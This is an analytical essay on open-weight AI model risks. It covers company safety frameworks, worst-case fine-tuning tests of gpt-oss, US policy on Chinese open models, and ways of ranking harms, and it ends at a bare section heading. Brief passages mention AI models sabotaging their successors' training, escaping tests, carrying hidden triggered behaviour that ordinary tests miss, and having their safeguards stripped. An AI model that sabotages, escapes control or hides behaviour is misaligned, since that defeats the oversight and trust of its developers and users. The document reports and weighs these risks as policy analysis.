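The choice of risk categories matters more for open models than for closed ones. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer can still sell access to it with better safeguards, but probably has to keep the weights private.

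### How the lists have changed

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The framework's categories were cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). The April 2025 revision removed persuasion and split autonomy into three parts. One of these, AI self-improvement, became a tracked category. The other two, a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its ability to survive and copy itself, went onto a new list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

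OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological weapons on its research list. It reasoned that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem properly outside a classified setting. The decision helps explain why OpenAI tracks biological risks. To track a risk, OpenAI must believe not only that it could kill an enormous number of people, but also that AI could remove a real obstacle and that OpenAI can measure whether a model does so.

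OpenAI restored persuasion a year later in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers the four risks in the EU code, but puts cyber offence first, whereas the code puts CBRN first. It sets three levels of risk for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI apparently restored the category to meet regulators' requirements rather than because it had changed its mind.

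Anthropic's list has changed in a different direction. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it replaced this with a checkpoint that only prompts further tests, and added a threshold for speeding up AI research. In March 2025 it added one for substantial help to the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, and the version in force since 8 July lists four threats:

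- known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, made by people with basic technical training
- new kinds, made by a well-funded team, that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems on which important organisations rely
- automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and above all AI itself

Two of the four are biological or chemical, and cyber offence has no entry. This is odd, because Anthropic held back Mythos Preview over cyber risks and names offensive cyber operations as a priority in its proposals to governments.

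The rewrite also weakened the link between thresholds and releases. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter by itself. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained.

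Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and machine-learning research. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Harmful manipulation means using a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Meta's framework of February 2025 has the shortest list of risks, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It is also the most relevant to open weights, because Meta was then releasing the weights of its main models. Meta committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe in either area, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable such a catastrophe.

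| Framework | Weapons and hacking | Dangers from the AI itself | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyber, CBRN | Autonomy | Tracked |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber | Self-improvement | Removed |
| OpenAI, May 2026, for legal compliance | Cyber, CBRN | Loss of control | Listed, with no levels set |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | CBRN | Automated AI research; autonomy as a checkpoint | None |
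| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, in two entries | Sabotage, automated research | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological, cyber | Autonomy, machine-learning research | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyber | Machine-learning research, misalignment | Added |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological | None | None |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026 | Cyber, biological | Loss of control | Large-scale persuasion |

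Most of the changes to developers' lists have regrouped risks. OpenAI now has three tracked categories instead of four, but it names eight if its five research categories are included. Within CBRN, both OpenAI and Anthropic now put less emphasis on nuclear and radiological risks and focus mainly on biological and chemical ones. OpenAI tests mainly for biological skill because it believes biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. More specific concerns about self-improvement, sabotage and evading control have replaced a vague concern about "autonomy".

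Anthropic's risk reports cover these newer worries at length. The February *Risk Report* (2026), which applies the policy to the company's own models, has about 45 pages on sabotage and 24 on chemical and biological weapons. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 on misalignment. However, the February report rated novel chemical and biological weapons as the highest of its four risks, at "low" with substantial uncertainty, compared with "very low" or "very low but not negligible" for the others. The sabotage Anthropic has in mind would happen mainly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, so that danger has little to do with whether anyone publishes the weights.

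Biology is on every list in the table, and cyber offence is on every list except Anthropic's two. The companies borrow from one another, so this agreement is less significant than it would be if they had written their lists independently. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its five criteria and Anthropic's policy as the model for some of its reporting.

### Harms left to the usage policy

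Persuasion is the only everyday misuse that OpenAI removed from its list of tracked risks. Fraud and abuse imagery were never on the list. Phishing was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, but by the time the company wrote a framework, it was handling such misuse through its rules for customers.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and because much of the answer has to come from society, for example through labels that show where a picture or recording came from. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and said at the time that it would keep restricting their use for political campaigning and lobbying and keep investigating influence operations.

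Anthropic tracks only a few catastrophic risks because it thinks concentrating on them produces better safeguards than spreading work thinly across many. It leaves child safety, self-harm and political bias to other teams. To choose which risks to track, it considers how much damage a threat could do and how likely that is, whether AI adds something that other technology does not, whether the scenario fits the historical record, and how much warning there would be. The historical record would support tracking cyberattacks, which are common and costly, but would give little support for tracking biological attacks, which have been rare, unless AI changes the pattern. The warning criterion gives a stronger reason to track biological attacks, because a contagious agent could spread widely before anyone noticed.

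Critics were not convinced that OpenAI should stop its dedicated tests of persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that area. The argument that society should deal with persuasion is also weak on its own, because society also deals with biological risks, by screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, and OpenAI still tracks those. OpenAI could at least have put persuasion on its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons.

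The severity argument is more consistent, because no known influence operation has killed thousands of people. But it depends on a definition that OpenAI chose. Abuse imagery arguably meets the criterion of irreparable harm, since nobody can recall pictures already circulating, and fails only the criterion of scale.

A more serious problem arises when a company publishes weights, because it can't then monitor how the model is used. OpenAI writes in its legal document that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation. Leaving the smaller harms to a usage policy is sensible for a hosted model, but for an open one it means that fraud, abuse and manipulation are subject to neither a threshold before release nor supervision afterwards.

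### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI used its framework to decide whether to release the weights of gpt-oss. Ordinary tests would have shown only how the model behaved as supplied. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release.

They did this for biology by collecting tasks related to creating a threat and training the model on them by trial and error, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code that solves "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Then they compared the altered models with other companies' open models and with leading closed ones.

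The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both areas. So gpt-oss was also below High, even after being deliberately trained for misuse. Compared with other open models, it at most slightly increased the biological ability available to the public. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The first comparison tests absolute danger and the second tests marginal risk, so OpenAI did not rely only on a baseline that changes with every new release.

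The reassurance about gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's contestable rating of o3, a model that had beaten most expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI evidently thought that such knowledge fell short of meaningful help to a novice. Active Site's laboratory trial gives that view some support, but a company with a stricter threshold might have withheld the weights on the basis of the same scores.

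The tests also measured what one team could do with the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and the company can't withdraw gpt-oss if better methods show that it is more capable.

In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. His objection applies mostly to hosted models, since the framework lists fine-tuning as a suitable test when OpenAI plans to release weights.

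The choice of categories shaped the experiment. The researchers did not train gpt-oss to be as persuasive or deceptive as possible, although OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a category until four months earlier. The published results therefore don't show whether such a version would have done better than existing open models. The tests are good evidence that the decision to release gpt-oss depended on its biological and cyber offence risks, and that OpenAI judged neither large enough to stop the release.

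### Cyber reaches the top threshold

For more than a year after the revision, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level in any category. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single high-level instruction.

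*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about Critical models. OpenAI later had to decide this with a Critical model in its own research systems, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, isolated its research systems more strictly and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

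In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for releasing the model. OpenAI could thus still offer customers a hosted model at the highest threshold, but it could not have kept such safeguards on an open-weight model.

OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but does not appear to have published a third version by early December, and the three tracked categories seem to be unchanged. Its publications since August concern the stages of a model's life more than the list of dangers, and its attention has moved towards what a model might do before anyone outside the company can use it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and mentions a framework in preparation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November,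 sets out separate controls for research, use by staff and public release.

Anthropic's recent decisions have also been about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might delay it again in January.

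Anthropic took these steps although its policy has no threshold for cyber offence. It can hold back a model for reasons the policy does not list, so a missing category is poor evidence that a company ignores a danger. The omission matters more to anyone who uses the policy as a template, because an open developer who adopted only Anthropic's four threats would have no rule against publishing a model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview.

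## US policy from 2025: promoting open weights while keeping some security concerns

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights and stay ready to restrict them. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI Action Plan that promoted open models and proposed no limits on publishing them. Since then, officials and members of Congress have continued to raise several security concerns, mainly about models from China. Their main complaints are that Chinese developers copied American models and that American companies are coming to depend on the copies, with biological risks a small part of the dispute.

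### What the AI Action Plan kept

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) gives three practical reasons for favouring open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep confidential data to themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The White House also saw strategic value in American models becoming the standard abroad. It left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and named no dangers in that part of the plan. It gave NTIA the new job of helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

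The dangers appear in other parts of the plan.

| Danger | What the White House recommended |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Federal tests of frontier models, and a centre for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure |
| CBRN weapons and explosives | Federal tests of frontier models |
| Engineered pathogens | Screening of DNA orders, data sharing among DNA suppliers, federal tests |
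| Deepfakes | Standards for dealing with faked evidence in court |
| Misinformation | Removal of the subject from a federal guide to managing AI risks |
| Unpredictable AI behaviour | Research on understanding and controlling AI systems |
| Models from rival states | Tests for backdoors, censorship and foreign influence |

A quick reading of the AI Action Plan could suggest that biology was the reason for caution that survived the change of president, because biosecurity has its own section with an unusually firm measure. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of trusting their word. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed this revival of a Biden administration rule, which was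 one of the centre's main recommendations.

But none of the plan's biological measures restricts weights. A DNA supplier checks an order the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. The federal tests could reveal that a model helps with pathogens, but the plan attaches no consequence to that result. The plan kept DNA screening, at least on paper, but did not restore the biological rule in Biden's order that applied directly to models, a lower reporting threshold for those trained on biological sequences.

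The plan also kept security concerns other than biology. Its main sentence on national security lists cyberattacks first, then CBRN weapons and explosives, and a separate section covers protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. The White House expected rival states to soon have models with risks similar to those in American frontier models. NTIA had reasoned similarly when it proposed testing closed models for early warning of risks from open ones.

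The White House mentioned biological and hacking risks, but neither affected its policy on open weights. It wanted the federal risk guide to stop mentioning misinformation, which had been the main reason for delaying GPT-2's release. It was still concerned about sexual deepfakes, but treated them as a matter for the Take It Down Act, which covers the images and not the models that make them.

### From data collection to copying

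Members of Congress were already objecting to Chinese models on other grounds. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American investors. The committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. In June the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries unless the agencies first got approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

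The worry about data applies to DeepSeek's hosted service but much less to open weights, which a company can run on its own servers. A rule based on a model's national origin covers both, although the danger that prompted it comes mainly from the hosted service.

In 2026 the complaint shifted to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The White House warned in April that Chinese developers were distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as DW reported. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation the same month and wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

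The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* connects copying American models to misuse. American developers build in safeguards against using their models to develop weapons, find and exploit software flaws, produce tailored disinformation, or synthesise dangerous chemical or biological agents. A Chinese developer that distils such a model may reproduce its abilities without its safeguards, and terrorists, criminals and hostile states could then use the copy. The case against Chinese open models therefore includes biological risk, though it is in the last of the four uses listed.

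The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to distillation or China, because anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open model that an American company trained from scratch.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made the dispute urgent. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web-interface coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who thought American laboratories would be unlikely to lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious competitors.

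The administration did not turn against open weights in response. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed calls for new controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". On 22 July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K3 as US-China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026) reports that the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Moonshot or adding it to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organisations. Moonshot still published the weights within days.

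Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) distinguished small-scale or authorised distillation from a covert, large-scale kind that uses fake accounts or breaks a company's terms. This distinction lets the government punish Moonshot without discouraging American open developers. It also meant that the official accusation concerned how Moonshot had built Kimi K3, not what people might do with it. Bessent tied his threat to theft, even though the British and American test of the model's hacking skills came out in the same week.

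It is uncertain whether distillation explains Kimi K3's success. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the credit belonged to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind the model. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and said distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If Neaher is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese developers less than US officials hope.

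The threatened sanctions would also have a limited effect on access to weights. Axios reported that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off Americans without a licence from a developer's models. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but someone who already had the files could keep using them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is on the list but has still published some of the most capable open models of 2026.

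### Bills on testing and on American open models

Congress has moved slowly towards more federal testing. For the 2026 financial year, House appropriators set aside $10 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones (The Star, *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*, 2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29–0. Rep. Foushee (2026), who introduced the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, said it would give CAISI a basis in law and direct it to measure the risks of frontier systems. The bill does not appear to require testing before release, a requirement Amodei proposed the following month.

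Two other proposals would protect closed models. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets foreign adversaries who extract the key features of closed American models. A draft of a much broader bill, U.S. Congress' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that government auditors would examine how well companies guard their weights and how secure the open-source ecosystem is. Guarding weights matters only to developers who already intend to keep them private, so neither proposal gives more developers a reason to keep their weights private.

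The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would go further in promoting openness. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September 2026, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The Act would have the Commerce Department look for obstacles to the use of American open models and help remove them. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for accuracy, censorship and safeguards against misuse, and for risks to personal and company data, supply chains and national security, including CBRN threats.

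CBRN comes near the end of this list. More importantly, Evans's description applies the risk assessment only to foreign models. An open model that could guide someone through making a virus would be equally dangerous whether a company in Beijing or in California had published it, so an assessment meant to prevent an epidemic would cover both. Limiting the assessment to foreign models makes much more sense for censorship or stolen data, where the developer's identity matters.

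### The House chairmen's report

Moolenaar and Garbarino had described their investigation in April as one into national security and cybersecurity, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). By the end of July they had added economic security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Economic dependence then dominated the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published on 20 November. It has five findings:

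1. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes on those terms.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.
4. China promotes open release deliberately to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for what they built up this way.
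5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and their behaviour and security may differ from other models' in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The page numbers in the table of contents give a rough measure of how much each reason contributes.

| Reason | Where it appears | Pages of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Findings 1, 2 and 4 | 12 |
| Copying of American models | Finding 3 | 2 |
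| Growing capability and hidden behaviour | Finding 5 | 5 |
| Cyberattack | Foreword, and an annex on Zhipu and China's military cyber force | No separate finding |
| Espionage through users' data | No heading | No separate finding |
| Biology | No heading | No separate finding |

The table shows only emphasis, because the text under a heading can discuss a danger that the heading omits. Still, the chairmen evidently did not think biology needed its own finding or recommendation. In the foreword, they use hacking to illustrate the danger of misuse.

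The chairmen compare dependence on Chinese models with dependence on telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from.

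The examples in the report suggest that US companies use Chinese models but depend on them only moderately. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, built into a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others.

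The comparison with Huawei overlooks the fact that a developer can't recall a published model. This is a serious problem if the model is dangerous, but it also protects customers from losing access. If Beijing banned exports of Qwen, Airbnb would still have its copy. The chairmen's evidence about future models is stronger. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced systems. A company that had built its products around Chinese models might then have to pay more or fall behind.

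The fear of espionage through data collection, central to the 2025 report on DeepSeek, has become much less prominent. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. They now emphasise the theft of American companies' model outputs through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

A developer might train hidden behaviour into a model, such as writing insecure code or slanting its answers only in rare circumstances, and a buyer's usual tests would probably miss it. CNAS (2026) adds that widespread use of Chinese systems can spread their ideology and security weaknesses even if nobody in Beijing intends it. Hidden behaviour is the best reason to treat a model's origin as a risk in itself, because it depends on who trained the model. The finding is worded as a possibility, though, and open weights at least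 let outsiders examine the model, which a hosted Chinese service would not.

The report's strongest evidence of dangerous capability concerns the cyber skills of Zhipu's newest open model. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. That developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST also identified the model as the most capable open one for cyber tasks so far. The chairmen add that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The gap from April to September is five months, which is hardly shorter than six and within the lag that AISI measured in July. The increase in absolute ability is more alarming, because anyone can now download a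 capability that recently seemed too dangerous to sell.

The chairmen also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is closer to a documented harm than most of the evidence on hacking. However, DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attacker may have used that instead of downloaded weights.

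### What the recommendations would and wouldn't prevent

The chairmen's first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", calls for a national effort to produce open models that can compete with Chinese ones. This would address dependence on Chinese models well and hidden behaviour fairly well. It would not reduce the risks of hacking or biological weapons, and might increase both, because the safeguards on a capable American open model would be just as easy to remove. If the chairmen mainly feared misuse by criminals or terrorists, they would have little reason to ask for more open models from any country.

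Their 12 recommendations also include records of which models a product contains, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always neglect security to save money up front. That is a fair argument for a rule, since a company that showed restraint voluntarily would be at a disadvantage.

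Amodei had objected in July that banning business use would not stop malicious users. This is a strong objection to a ban meant to prevent attacks. If a water company replaced Qwen with an American model, a hacker with a copy of Zhipu's model could still attack the plant. The ban could also hurt defenders, such as the staff at Hugging Face who used a Zhipu model to investigate a break-in when American models refused. The objection is much weaker against the chairmen's narrower ban, because its main purpose is to keep untrusted software out of government work and essential services, which doesn't depend on criminals obeying it.

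Export controls face a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only if applied at the right points. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It could comply because the models' weights were still private, but no developer could obey such an order for weights that people had already downloaded. US export rules also give the government no direct way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.

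The US government can try to slow Chinese developers earlier by controlling the chips they train on and making American models harder to distil, but neither barrier is secure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire recounted the White House's allegation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, Moonshot got past both controls in building one model. Tighter enforcement might still delay the next model, whether its greatest danger turned out to be biological, digital or commercial.

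## Why the ranking of risks changes with the test applied

People who disagree about which danger matters most often accept the same evidence. They rank the dangers differently because they disagree on four questions:

1. Does the size of a harm count for more, or its certainty?
2. How much of the harm is due to open weights, and not to closed models or older tools?
3. Can defenders adapt in time?
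4. Would withholding the next model's weights prevent the harm?

The table ranks the five harms under each question, and the first question has two columns. A rank of 1 marks the strongest case for restriction. The ranks are judgements based on the evidence as of late 2026, and some are close calls.

| Harm | Size | Certainty | Due to open weights | Hard to defend against in time | Preventable by withholding |
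|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2: could kill millions | 5: no known epidemic started with a model's help | 2: hosted models guard this subject best | 2: vaccines take years | 2: delay helps only if someone uses it to build defences |
| Cyber offence | 3: billions of dollars, some deaths | 2: real attacks, though often by an unknown model | 3: hackers often get past closed models' safeguards | 4: fixes can spread fast, except to old equipment | 1: flaws fixed during a delay stay fixed |
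| Abuse imagery | 5: grave for each victim, but no single mass disaster | 1: identified victims | 1: offenders want models they can retrain in private | 3: removal comes late and copies survive | 3: too late for still images, not for new abilities |
| Persuasion | 4: could tip a close election | 3: large effects in experiments, small ones in daily use | 4: hosted models already persuade | 5: most effects fade | 5: small open models already persuade well |
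| Loss of control | 1: could threaten everyone | 4: models have escaped tests, with limited damage | 5: the known escapes involved closed models | 1: a model that spread by itself might be impossible to stop | 4: companies can lose control of unpublished models |

Biology ranks second in four of the five columns and first in none. Adding the ranks would tie biology, cyber offence and abuse imagery at 13 each, but adding is wrong because the size of a harm would be no reason to withhold open weights if they contributed nothing to it. The answers are more like factors in a multiplication, where one figure near zero cancels several large ones. Loss of control has such a figure in the third column. Whether biology has one depends on how someone treats a danger that has not yet caused any known harm.

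### Size or certainty

The case for ranking risks by size first is based on expected harm. Ryan Greenblatt puts the deaths from a pandemic like COVID-19 at 30 million. If open weights raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, they would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year, or 300 if they raised it by 0.001 points.

Suppose open weights also led to more cyberattacks on hospitals, and 3,000 patients a year died as a result. That number and the three increases in the table are illustrative.

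| Rise in the yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 3,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 30,000 | Ten times as many |
| 0.01 points | 3,000 | The same |
| 0.001 points | 300 | A tenth as many |

Nobody has measured this increase, and waiting would not reveal it. The top row means one extra pandemic in 1,000 years, and the bottom row means one in 100,000 years. Ten years without an extra pandemic would be about 99% likely in the first case and 99.99% likely in the second.

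This uncertainty strengthens the case for putting size first. Someone who thought 0.1 and 0.001 equally likely should expect about 15,000 pandemic deaths a year, five times the hospital deaths. They would need to be more than 91% confident in the lower figure to rank the hospitals higher. People who put certainty first can answer that this reasoning lets anyone move a risk up the ranking by imagining a larger disaster.

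### Turning a capability test into a risk estimate

Righetti tried to replace a single guess about the danger with several smaller estimates that others can check. The method multiplies six inputs. The table gives Righetti's rating of the evidence and the figures for the group of about 20 million people who have a science degree and could afford the equipment.

| Input | Without AI help | With AI help | Evidence | What could improve it |
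|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 20 million | Strong | Little needed |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Weak | Laboratory trials |
| Share who would also overcome practical obstacles | About a third | About a third | Medium | Trials of planning |
| Share who try in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million | Weak | Security agencies' private records |
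| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Weak | Expert judgement, within wide limits |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Strong | Records of natural epidemics |

Of the weak inputs, the laboratory one is the easiest to improve, and researchers have begun to measure it. Righetti helped lead the Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its planners had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the results are compatible with an AI group success rate anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. The upper limit would mean a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, slightly more than the ten that Righetti's scenario assumes.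 The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it can't quite rule out a ten-point gain. It also used simplified, separate tasks, so it doesn't fully match the scenario.

A larger trial could settle that point for current models. If novices and trained biologists repeatedly gained nothing from the models, people who rank risks mainly by size should rank biology much lower. People who rank risks mainly by certainty should rank biology higher if investigators foiled a plot and found that a model had supplied a step the plotter could not have managed alone.

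The number of people who would try is much harder to establish. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a plant poison, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend such an attack is above ten a year, about 30 times as many. The effect of this number also depends on the other inputs in Righetti's model. If only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. An AI model that made an attack easier might also make it more tempting, and a laboratory trial can't measure that.

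The uncertainty grows at each step of the estimate. Among the experts and forecasters who reviewed it, the typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Their middle estimates were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of the argument first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

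Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built similar models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine. Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the link between an AI model's capabilities and the resulting risk is too complex to calculate directly, so the method has to rely on expert judgement.

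### Deaths, money and sexual abuse

Even perfect estimates would use different units. Righetti counts deaths, then converts them into money at about $8.75 million each, a value that US emergency planners use. Murray and colleagues measure economic damage, which suits ransomware but offers no obvious way to count a patient who dies because a hospital's computers are down. Abuse imagery is counted in pictures, reports or victims.

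There is no agreed way to convert deaths into money. If OpenAI's definition of severe harm is read as harm to 2,000 people or $200 billion in damage, it implies a value of $100 million per person, more than ten times the value Righetti uses.

Sexual abuse is even harder to assign a monetary value. Economists usually value a life by looking at what people pay, or accept in wages, for a small change in their own risk of dying. A child whose abuse images are circulating never accepted a risk in exchange for anything, and was wronged by someone else. Those who put documented abuse first can therefore object that giving it a monetary value would make it seem like something enough benefit could justify.

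People who compare expected harms can reply that governments with limited money already rank harms, and that victims tend to be ignored when no value is assigned to them. American severity thresholds support this reply because they leave out abuse imagery. But they also support the objection, because the legislators who wrote them chose units that could hardly measure this harm.

Release decisions seldom require a common scale for all five dangers. A company with a new image generator has to consider abuse imagery, and one with a new language model has to consider biological risks and hacking. Each can compare the harm with the benefits of its model. A common scale matters more to a government that has to divide one testing budget among all five.

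### How much open weights add

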